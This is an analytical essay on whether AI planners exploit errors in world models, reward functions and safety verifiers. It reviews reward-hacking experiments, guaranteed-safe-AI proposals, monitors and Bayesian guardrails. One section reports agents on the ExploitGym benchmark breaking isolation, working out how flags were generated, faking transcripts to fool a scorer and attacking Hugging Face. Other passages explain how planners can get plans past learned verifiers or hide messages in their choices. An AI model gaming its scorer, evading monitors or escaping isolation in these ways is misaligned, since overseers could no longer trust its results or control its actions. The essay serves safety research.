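A plan that rests on a false prediction usually fails. If a robot plans to drive through a wall, it hits the wall, and the developers notice and fix the model. Jacob Cannell similarly compared planners to image generators. Pushing an image generator too hard towards "a face" produces a picture that nobody would mistake for a person. He argued that a planner that exploited its model in the same way would produce an unrealistic plan, which would fail without doing much harm. The dangerous case would be a realistic plan for a bad outcome, which would require good predictions and an evaluator that couldn't tell good outcomes from bad ones. He also expected developers to keep improving the evaluator alongside the planner.

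The record so far mostly supports this objection. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the known cases of agents exploiting flawed reward functions as typically benign, though unintended. But the objection is much stronger for errors about the task than for errors about unmeasured side effects.

A hypothetical warehouse robot earns 100 points for putting a crate on a shelf and loses one point per second. Its usual route takes 30 seconds and earns 70 points. The planner finds a shortcut that the model predicts will take 20 seconds and earn 80 points. The table compares two errors that could have caused this prediction.

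| | Error about the task | Error about a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| What the model wrongly predicts | The crate will stay on during a sharp turn | Driving over a cable will not damage it |
| Predicted score | 80 | 80 |
| What happens | The crate falls off and never reaches the shelf | The crate reaches the shelf in 20 seconds, but the cable is damaged |
| Recorded score | −20 | 80 |
| True value, if the damage costs 50 points | −20 | 30 |
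| What the robot does after learning from the recorded score | Goes back to the usual route | Takes the shortcut again |

If one failure is enough to correct the model, the error about the task does 90 points of harm once. The error about the cable does 40 points of harm on every delivery, so its total is higher by the third delivery and reaches 40,000 points after 1,000. Training on the results doesn't reduce this harm, because the recorded score matches the prediction. Even if a camera records the damage and the world model learns to predict it, the robot will still take the shortcut until someone adds the damage to the score.

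A similar process may explain why the failures that remain in language models are hard to see. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that these models hack their reward by learning to produce answers that look good to the evaluator, and that the result rarely looks like total failure at the task. Developers correct the failures that their evaluation catches, so the remaining ones tend to be those it misses.

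Some plans also do harm when they fail. Boney and colleagues tested a gradient-based planner on a simulated chemical reactor, where it did not raise output as predicted and drove the pressure over the limit. In a real plant, learning of that error by experience could have been very expensive.

Still, the warehouse example supports premise 5 only in part. The robot causes damage only where doing so saves time, and most side effects of this kind would be minor. The example also depends more on the evaluator than on the world model, because even a robot that correctly predicted the damage would drive over the cable if nobody had given the cable a value. Errors in the world model add to the danger mainly by hiding harm from people who rely on the model's predictions to approve a plan, and by leading the agent into irreversible accidents.

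### Do more capable agents exploit their rewards more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's capability affects its use of a flawed reward in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them and measured a separate "true" reward. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. The table shows whether larger networks led to lower true reward, and whether behaviour changed suddenly at some size.

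| Task | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic control | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic control | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
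| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose control | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for a high average speed. Agents with small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road so they never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway moved faster, but the average journey took longer.

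This resembles the damaged cable because the agent succeeds by the measure it was given but causes a problem that the measure leaves out. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low, but it would have been unpopular because the public could see few signs of infection. The glucose result depends heavily on what counts as the true reward. The larger networks reduced patients' health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the viewpoint of a patient who wanted the lowest expected cost, though other patients might prefer the lower risk.

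True reward did not fall in the other four cases. When the Riverraid agent earned reward for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the real game. A few agents, though, exploited an error in the simulator itself, a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward, while the flawed reward stayed about the same. More virus testing gave the epidemic agent better information, but its true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Most of the flawed rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have had little warning.

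The four sudden changes are the most worrying result for developers who plan to test small agents before building larger ones. The researchers tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. Each detector they reported did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of the five test sets.

These experiments support the claim that more capable agents can exploit flaws that weaker agents miss. But the agents had no world model to plan in, and a larger network doesn't give an agent an understanding of its reward. The researchers also chose the flaws in advance, so five cases out of nine is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

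### Larger language models and learned evaluators

In the 2022 OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not find the same pattern in larger language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and measured the results with the large one. To test the effect of capability, they compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

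The larger language model gave better answers at the start and gained less from optimisation. The gap between predicted and true reward was almost the same for both sizes, although the researchers had thought the larger model might exploit the reward model faster. True reward also peaked at almost the same distance from the original behaviour. Results were similar with a much larger reward model. These findings are evidence against the idea that capability by itself makes exploitation worse, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

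The size of the reward model mattered much more. For best-of-N, the true reward closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the model's original behaviour, measures how hard the system has optimised. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly exploitation cancels them. True reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$. If $\beta$ halves and $\alpha$ stays the same, the value of $d$ at the peak doubles. Because $d^2$ is roughly $\ln N-1$, where $N$ is the number of answers, a peak at 150 answers would move to about 26 million. That figure is unreliable because the experiments went only to 60,000 answers, but the direction of the change agrees with the earlier calculation for right and wrong answers.

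Gao and colleagues also used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback over $k$ rounds would raise the final true reward by an amount proportional to $\log k$. They didn't test this prediction, and they expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), studied methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. These methods also led to overoptimisation. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, so in this respect the less capable models were more easily misled.

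The more recent *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) concentrates on how much data the evaluator learns from. It finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human-style comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is how far the language model may move from its original behaviour, again measured by KL divergence. Once $K$ passes a level set by $\log M$, further optimisation brings no more benefit. Doubling the useful value of $K$ would require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. This sounds discouraging, but for best-of-N, $K$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. The number of answers worth generating therefore grows as a power of the amount of data. The formula fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters very well.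 It describes how much an evaluator can teach, and leaves open whether a more capable agent would exploit the same evaluator more.

The results may differ because Pan and colleagues chose flaws that took skill to exploit, for example by holding back exactly the right cars. If a reward model's errors are easy to exploit, for example by writing longer answers, a larger language model has little advantage in finding them. Capability would then matter most for flaws that only a skilled agent can exploit, which are also the flaws that tests on weaker agents are least likely to reveal.

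### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, a large group of capable agents put a lot of effort into finding out how they were being scored. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

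Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Over the next few days, they tried to learn how this check worked and defeat it. Some set up programs to send back information about the scorer after an agent submitted its answer. Others developed ways to make the transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained such fakes, and all the ones it found were small tests. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions.

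OpenAI had not implemented the check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out, so their mistake made an easy way of cheating look worse than it was. More accurate beliefs would have helped them cheat. This is how an agent would behave if it wanted a high score for the real outcome. It would try to correct its picture of the world, including the scorer, and use what it learned to get a score it had not earned.

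But the scorer was outside the agents. The incident shows that capable agents may study an external scorer to fool it, but not that they would look for plans that fool their own predictions. Fooling their own predictions would have made the attack less likely to succeed. Not every agent was simply trying to maximise its own score, either. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information.

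This evidence also reveals little about how such behaviour changes with capability, because METR did not compare these agents with weaker ones. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. The investigation covered dates set by OpenAI, and its scope did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

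Cheating had already complicated METR's attempts to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate from a June test was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable.

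### Do language-model agents plan in world models at all?

The agents on ExploitGym reasoned in text and ran commands. Unlike the robots and game-playing systems discussed earlier, they did not choose actions by searching a separate learned model for the highest-scoring plan. Developers can give a language-model agent a world model as a tool to simulate actions before taking them, but current agents rarely use it.

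Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested agents based on models that handle both images and text. On a range of tasks, including questions about images, the agents could use a generative world model to simulate the results of an action. Some did so less than 1% of the time. Agents misused about 15% of the simulations. Performance sometimes fell by up to 5% when a simulator was available or required.

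Some agents looked at only one possible future, failed to compare alternatives, or overrode the simulation with their own overconfident reasoning. Qian and colleagues also found that larger or more capable models called the world model less often. An agent that rarely calls a world model and doesn't compare the futures it shows can't exploit the model's errors the way a planner scoring 9,000 candidates can, so premise 3 barely applies to these agents so far.

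These agents still have to anticipate what their actions will do, and their expectations can be wrong in ways that make bad plans look good. But an expectation within a chain of reasoning doesn't come with a predicted outcome and score that researchers can compare with the real result, as Tian and colleagues did for robots. Qian and colleagues want future agents to learn when to simulate, how to interpret the results and how to act on them. An agent that learned to do this well would depend much more on the simulator's accuracy, and would have more chances to choose a plan because the simulator was wrong.

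## Can a verifier catch plans that exploit the world model?

Some safety proposals place a verifier between an AI system and the world. The verifier checks each plan against a world model and lets it through only if the predicted outcome meets a stated safety requirement. This can stop plans that the model predicts will do harm, but it can't by itself stop a plan that exploits the model, because the model wrongly predicts that such a plan will go well. Whether the verifier catches these plans therefore depends largely on how conservative the model's predictions are and whether the planner can exploit the verifier too.

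### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs.

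Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't give enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI's evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. A proof can cover every case in the model, including those that no one tests.

One of their examples is a self-driving car. The specification is a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model covers the car's parts, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

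The paper grades each part on a scale, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
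| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: automated tests that also examine the system's internal states | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The latent world models in the earlier experiments would be at level 1, a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. At level 8, the developer knows how much of the space of possible cases remains unchecked.

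They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. This is similar to scoring plans as pass or fail. But an agent usually has a task as well, and it still chooses the passing plan that does best on that task.

### How a proved plan can fail

Suppose a water treatment tank holds 100 litres and currently contains 98. A planner chooses a constant inflow of $u$ litres per minute and earns more reward for treating more water. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. In the world model, the drain removes 5 litres per minute, so while there is water in the tank, its level $x$ changes as follows:

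$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u-5$$

If $u$ is at most 5, the level never rises, so it never exceeds 98. This proves that every such plan is safe in the model.

In reality, the drain is partly blocked and removes only 4 litres per minute. With an inflow of 5, the level rises by a litre each minute and the tank overflows in the third minute. The proof is valid, but the model leaves out the blockage.

More search makes this failure more likely. Suppose the planner draws $N$ inflows at random between 0 and 5 and picks the highest, and the verifier approves all of them. The tank will eventually overflow unless every draw is 4 or less, so the probability of an overflow is $1-0.8^N$. That is 20% for one draw, 67% for five and 99% for twenty. The verifier has removed the plans that overflow in the model, but the reward still favours the plans that most exploit the blockage's absence from the model.

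Training the planner to pass the check can have a similar effect. Rejections train the planner to avoid hazards that the model includes, but not those the model omits. If a precaution takes time or reduces output and the verifier doesn't require it, training pushes the planner to drop it.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. They cite research on RowHammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. This violates an assumption that proofs about software normally make, that memory keeps what the program stored there.

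### Sound and learned verifiers

A verifier is sound if every plan it approves meets the specification in the model. With a sound verifier, the planner can exploit only errors in the model or the specification. The verifier for the tank was sound, and the only error was in the model.

Soundness doesn't require anyone to trust the system that finds the proof. Even when a proof is very hard to find, checking it is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. An untrusted AI can therefore propose both a plan and a proof, and the checker will reject the plan if the proof has a gap.

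A sound verifier generally has to reject some safe plans. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this for guardrails that decide whether an AI agent may run a program. For any nontrivial class of dangerous behaviour, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. A finite blacklist can't block all the dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a related result for language models that can produce any finite text. A guard can separate permitted from forbidden outputs perfectly only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. These theorems rule out a perfect general filter, but they allow a verifier that is sound but overcautious. They also don't apply to small closed problems like the tank, where a simple calculation settles every case.

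A learned verifier, such as a neural network that estimates whether a plan is safe, gives the planner something else to exploit. Even if the world model is perfect, the network may approve an unsafe plan. Turner's argument about agents that seek high ratings applies here, because such an agent gains as much from misleading the verifier as from making a safe plan.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, made a broader version of this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on helper systems to train or check it, and those plans may fail if the main system can exploit the helpers. FAR.AI judged the risk by how able the main system would be to exploit a helper and how much it would gain. It rated the risk as high when a helper's feedback trains the main system, as a reward model's does, and as low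 to medium when a helper only audits the finished system, because the main system then has no direct incentive to fool the helper and can't improve by trial and error.

These ratings were subjective, as were the researchers' estimates of a 20% chance someone would solve the problem before AI transforms society and a 35% chance nobody ever would. They had stronger evidence that current systems are exploitable. They knew of no machine-learning system for a nontrivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack, and they cited the attacks on KataGo as evidence that superhuman ability doesn't prevent exploitation.

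A planner is much more likely to get a bad plan past a learned verifier if it can consult the verifier many times. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. A planner that submits independently chosen bad plans until one passes has a 59% chance of succeeding within 9,000 attempts. A planner that learns from each rejection could do better still. Developers could reduce this risk by using the verifier only once, after the search has finished, and by not training the planner on the verifier's verdicts. Even then, the planner may already have selected a plan that looks normal to the verifier, as Tian and colleagues found when they tested prediction-based detectors on finished plans.

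### Can a cautious model stop a strong planner?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to be imperfect and propose several safeguards. Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate their paper, defended the safeguards in a published reply to critics in early 2025.

Over-approximation is the safeguard that best withstands a strong planner. The model predicts a range of outcomes wide enough to include the real one, and the verifier approves a plan only if it is safe for every outcome in that range. Ammann gave the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a prediction that can be reliable without being precise.

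For the tank, the model could allow for any drain rate from 3 to 5 litres per minute. The verifier would then approve only constant inflows of up to 3 litres per minute. If the real rate is within this range, no approved plan will overflow the tank, however large the search budget, which directly answers premise 3. However, this limit reduces output, since the real drain could handle 4 litres per minute.

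But the developers must choose a range that includes what can happen. If rainwater can also enter the tank and the model omits it, a wider range for the drain may not be enough. If they allow for a completely blocked drain and unlimited rain, the verifier will reject every plan, even one that adds no water. It is hard to find assumptions that are loose enough to be true but tight enough to let some useful plans pass.

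Ammann described a more ambitious use of over-approximation in biology. A verifier could prove, without simulating a whole human body, that a virus can't infect people. It would check whether any of the virus's proteins might help it through the membrane of a human cell, and reject the virus if so. She accepted that this would also block some useful gene therapies. She said a wider defence system built on this idea was beyond current capabilities.

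Another safeguard is to include uncertainty about the model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, this gives about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

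A strong planner makes $\varepsilon$ hard to estimate, because the error rate may be far lower on ordinary behaviour than on the plans it selects. The formula is still correct if $\varepsilon$ covers every plan the planner could choose, but showing that it does takes much more evidence than estimating an average error rate. Using many models helps only if at least one of them includes the hazard and the verifier gives that model enough weight.

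Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to read and audit the models. An engineer who saw the equation for the tank might ask what happens if the drain clogs, but a latent world model has no such equation to show. Even with a readable model, auditors have to notice what is missing, which is harder than checking what is there. Ammann suggested using narrow AI systems to find surprising consequences and counterexamples in specifications. Developers could similarly have a strong planner search the model offline, then ask experts to examine its highest-ranked plans.

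For very complex subjects, people may have to choose between a readable model and an accurate one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off for models of human behaviour, and say a model that predicted people very accurately would amount to a general AI.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out a dangerous plan would need an accurate picture of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI needs to predict the results of only the plan it chooses, while a verifier needs a model that is reliable for every plan the AI might propose. A model that is accurate enough for the AI to use may also be unreadable to the people who have to trust it.

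### What monitoring adds

A monitor can catch errors that nobody noticed in advance by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. In the tank, the model predicts that an inflow of 5 will keep the level at 98 litres, but after one minute the level is 99. A monitor that closes the inlet at that point prevents the overflow, even if it can't tell that the drain is blocked.

Ammann described a design that relies on a simple backup controller. The verifier only has to show that the system will stay in states from which the backup can recover over the next few steps, rather than prove that the advanced controller will be safe forever. If the advanced controller is about to take the system out of those states, the backup takes over. For the tank, the backup could shut the inlet. Verification is much easier with this design because the model has to be right over only a short period.

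The approach works well when errors develop slowly and people can reverse their effects. It is much weaker when a single action does permanent harm, because the first mismatch between prediction and reality may be the accident itself. A monitor also misses harm that its sensors don't measure. If the warehouse robot described earlier damages a cable but the crate arrives on time, a monitor that tracks only crates won't detect the damage.

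Ammann proposed another restriction for when developers don't trust the AI's choices. The verifier could require a proof that a solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which leaves it at most one bit of influence over the result. Free choice among 9,000 approved plans would give it about 13 bits, which it could use to pick a plan with a hidden purpose or to encode a message.

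Uniqueness does not protect against errors in the model, though. In the original model of the tank, "the highest constant inflow that never causes an overflow" has exactly one correct answer, 5 litres per minute. That inflow makes the real tank overflow sooner than any other approved inflow.

### What the critics still doubted

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* was one of the criticisms Ammann answered, remained unconvinced. He complained that advocates discussed closed, well-understood problems when arguing that guarantees were feasible, but near-future AI in general when arguing that they were necessary. He didn't believe anyone could build useful over-approximations or verify nontrivial safety properties as the proposals required. He called the agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration. One reader thought this was unfair because the paper was less than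 a year old and several funded projects were under way.

Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of runtime monitoring but said it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed" but less convincing as an objection to the design, because the proof holds only within the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still fits the world.

Another critic asked how anyone could model human psychology in a way that was guaranteed to cover every possible reaction. Ammann had said that the approach was meant for AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring a plan to be safe under all of them. For example, an AI might be able to persuade a guard to unlock a door. If the set includes that reaction,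 the verifier may have to reject almost every message to the guard, because it has no way to identify the persuasive ones. But it may approve a message that works if the set leaves the reaction out. A more persuasive AI makes such omissions more likely, because it can produce reactions that nobody has seen before.

Ammann largely conceded the point for open-ended conversation. She didn't consider the approach promising for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommended it for areas such as electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood. Her answer to manipulation is closer to containment, with people receiving verified solutions from the AI rather than talking to it freely.

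Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's co-authors, defended narrow guarantees with the example of a DNA synthesis machine. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine can't make anything else. The verifier would then only have to answer an easy question about the list, instead of the very hard biological question of which sequences are dangerous. A strong planner couldn't get past the check by finding a sequence that the model misjudges, though it could still look for mistakes in the list or for a machine without the check.

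### Why the UK's programme changed course

The most prominent attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

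ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme had cancelled its search for a team to develop specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. He had already thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would be selected. The programme decided to focus on tools that any AI system could use to write and check proofs.

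Ammann later became programme director. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says that the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building these tools. It says the programme made this change because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, and that it would now concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme would apply the tools first to cybersecurity, then to energy, transport and other physical systems as the tools matured.

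Neither reason is evidence that gatekeepers don't work. But the change means that the programme's first results will come from a field where world models are unusually easy to get right, so success there will be weak evidence that anyone can model a city or a hospital well enough.

Dalrymple also expects the tools to be useful for training AI. A developer who rewards code for passing tests may get code that works only on those tests. A proof checker is much harder to cheat, he argues, because the proof has to cover every case. Ammann adds that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully. Errors there are also the obvious ones for a planner to exploit if it can't fool the checker.

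### What a software proof covers

Verification works best on software because a program's code largely determines what it will do. The developer still has to assume that the hardware and some supporting software behave correctly, but doesn't need to learn a model of the program from data. The best-known verified program is seL4, the central component of an operating system. In HACMS, a US military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter.

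The main obstacle has been the labour of proving, which Ammann notes has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. She expects AI to change this. In her reply to critics, she reported that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

A proof covers only the statement it proves, however easy proofs become to produce. Suppose an AI proves that single-threaded test programs built from a certain software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The table shows what that proof would not cover.

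| What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Test programs built from the library | Other programs that use the library differently |
| One thread of execution | Errors that occur when several threads run at once |
| Crashes caused by memory errors | Wrong answers and other kinds of security flaw |
| Every input up to a set size | Larger inputs |

Within that scope, the attacker's ability makes no difference. An AI that tried a trillion permitted inputs would not find a memory crash, provided the assumptions about the hardware and supporting software hold. Few other defences against a strong planner have this property. But a capable attacker would turn to the cases in the right-hand column. A proof of this kind also doesn't show that an AI agent's plans will have good effects outside the computer.

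### Guardrails that estimate the risk of harm

For most real-world plans, nobody can yet write a complete model and specification. Some researchers therefore propose guardrails that rely on learned predictions.

In Yann LeCun's 2022 design for autonomous AI, an agent uses a learned world model to find plans that minimise a cost. LeCun proposes building guardrail objectives into that cost, such as a fixed penalty for harming people. The agent then has to take the guardrails into account whenever it chooses a plan, and a user can't remove them with a clever request. But the planner applies the guardrails to predicted outcomes. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot's arm will miss a bystander, the penalty is zero and the planner may choose that movement. The guardrail can't catch this error because it relies on the same world model as the planner.

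*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that assigns probabilities to many theories of the world based on the evidence so far. Among the reasonably plausible theories, it finds the one that predicts the most harm from an action, and blocks the action if the predicted harm exceeds a set limit.

To decide which theories are plausible enough, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the set of theories it keeps $I^\alpha$. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability of at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every step:

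$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\le\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i)$$

The proof requires that the set of theories include the true one and that $\alpha$ be less than $\delta$ times the guardrail's prior probability for that theory.

In the tank example, suppose the evidence gives a 90% probability that the drain removes 5 litres per minute and a 10% probability that it removes 4. With an inflow of 5, the tank is safe under the first theory and certain to overflow under the second. Averaging the two gives a 10% risk. A guardrail with $\alpha=0.05$ keeps both theories, predicts an overflow and blocks the plan. With $\alpha=0.2$ it drops the less likely theory and approves the plan. If no theory includes a blockage, the guardrail approves the plan at any $\alpha$, just as the sound verifier did.

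Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simple game. An agent took up to 25 steps, and at each one it chose one of ten actions and received a reward. If the reward was too high, the game "exploded" and ended, so earning reward conflicted with staying safe. The guardrail considered 1,024 possible rules for how rewards depended on the actions.

With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the risk over all the theories.

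The useful settings of $\alpha$ are also hard to guarantee. Each of the 1,024 theories started with the same probability, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001. In practice, the inequality held much more often than the theorem guaranteed at larger values of $\alpha$, but partly because the guardrail overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. However, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of exploding, and a planner that seeks high reward in this game tends to choose those actions.

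The paper also considers an agent that tampers with the record of harm. A theory that predicts real harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm make the same predictions as long as the records are correct, so the evidence can't distinguish them. A cautious guardrail keeps both theories, and can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the theory that predicts real harm. Once tampering has succeeded, the false records become evidence for the theory that predicts recorded harm, which is the wrong one.

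### Does more computation make the guardrail safer?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops this idea into a design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another, the inference machine, uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. The system has no goals of its own, and it can act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. The researchers plan to adapt existing language models for this job first, and eventually want to train a system from scratch.

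The paper warns that a world model that settles on one explanation can be overconfident, and that a planner can exploit this by finding "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by keeping every plausible explanation and reporting its uncertainty.

Its most important claim for premise 4 is that more computation makes the guardrail more accurate. The training method has a single best solution, the correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions. The developers can generate as much artificial training data from the theories as their computing power allows, so a shortage of real question-and-answer data doesn't limit the inference machine. With enough computation, its answers should approach the correct probabilities. If this works, the guardrail could improve along with the planner it checks.

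This claim is about what happens in the limit, but any real guardrail will have finite computation. The paper says that training can miss a good theory, and compares the problem to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Giving the system all existing scientific theories would help, but wouldn't reveal one that nobody has thought of. More computation also can't supply evidence that the data lacks. At best, the guardrail would detect its own uncertainty and block the plan.

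The planner searches for a useful plan that the guardrail will rate as safe, while the guardrail searches for a plausible theory under which that plan does harm. If the planner's search grows faster than the guardrail's errors become rare, the planner may still find plans that exploit those errors. The paper therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. It also proposes extra reasoning on suspicious cases, wider safety margins when the estimate is uncertain, and rejection of questions that rest on extremely unlikely assumptions. These measures are sensible, but the paper reports no experiment in which a strong planner tries to defeat them. Bengio and colleagues also list loopholes in a learned risk estimator as an open problem.

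A newer paper from a team led by Yoshua Bengio, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), concentrates on a different danger: the predictor might develop goals and deceive its users. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes a system built to make honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. This would remove one reason to distrust a learned guardrail, but the guardrail could still make honest mistakes, and those are enough for an adversarial plan to exploit.

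Bengio has also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could turn the predictor into an agent with similar guarantees. If that agent searched for the actions with the best predicted results, it would again tend to favour actions whose results the predictor overestimates.
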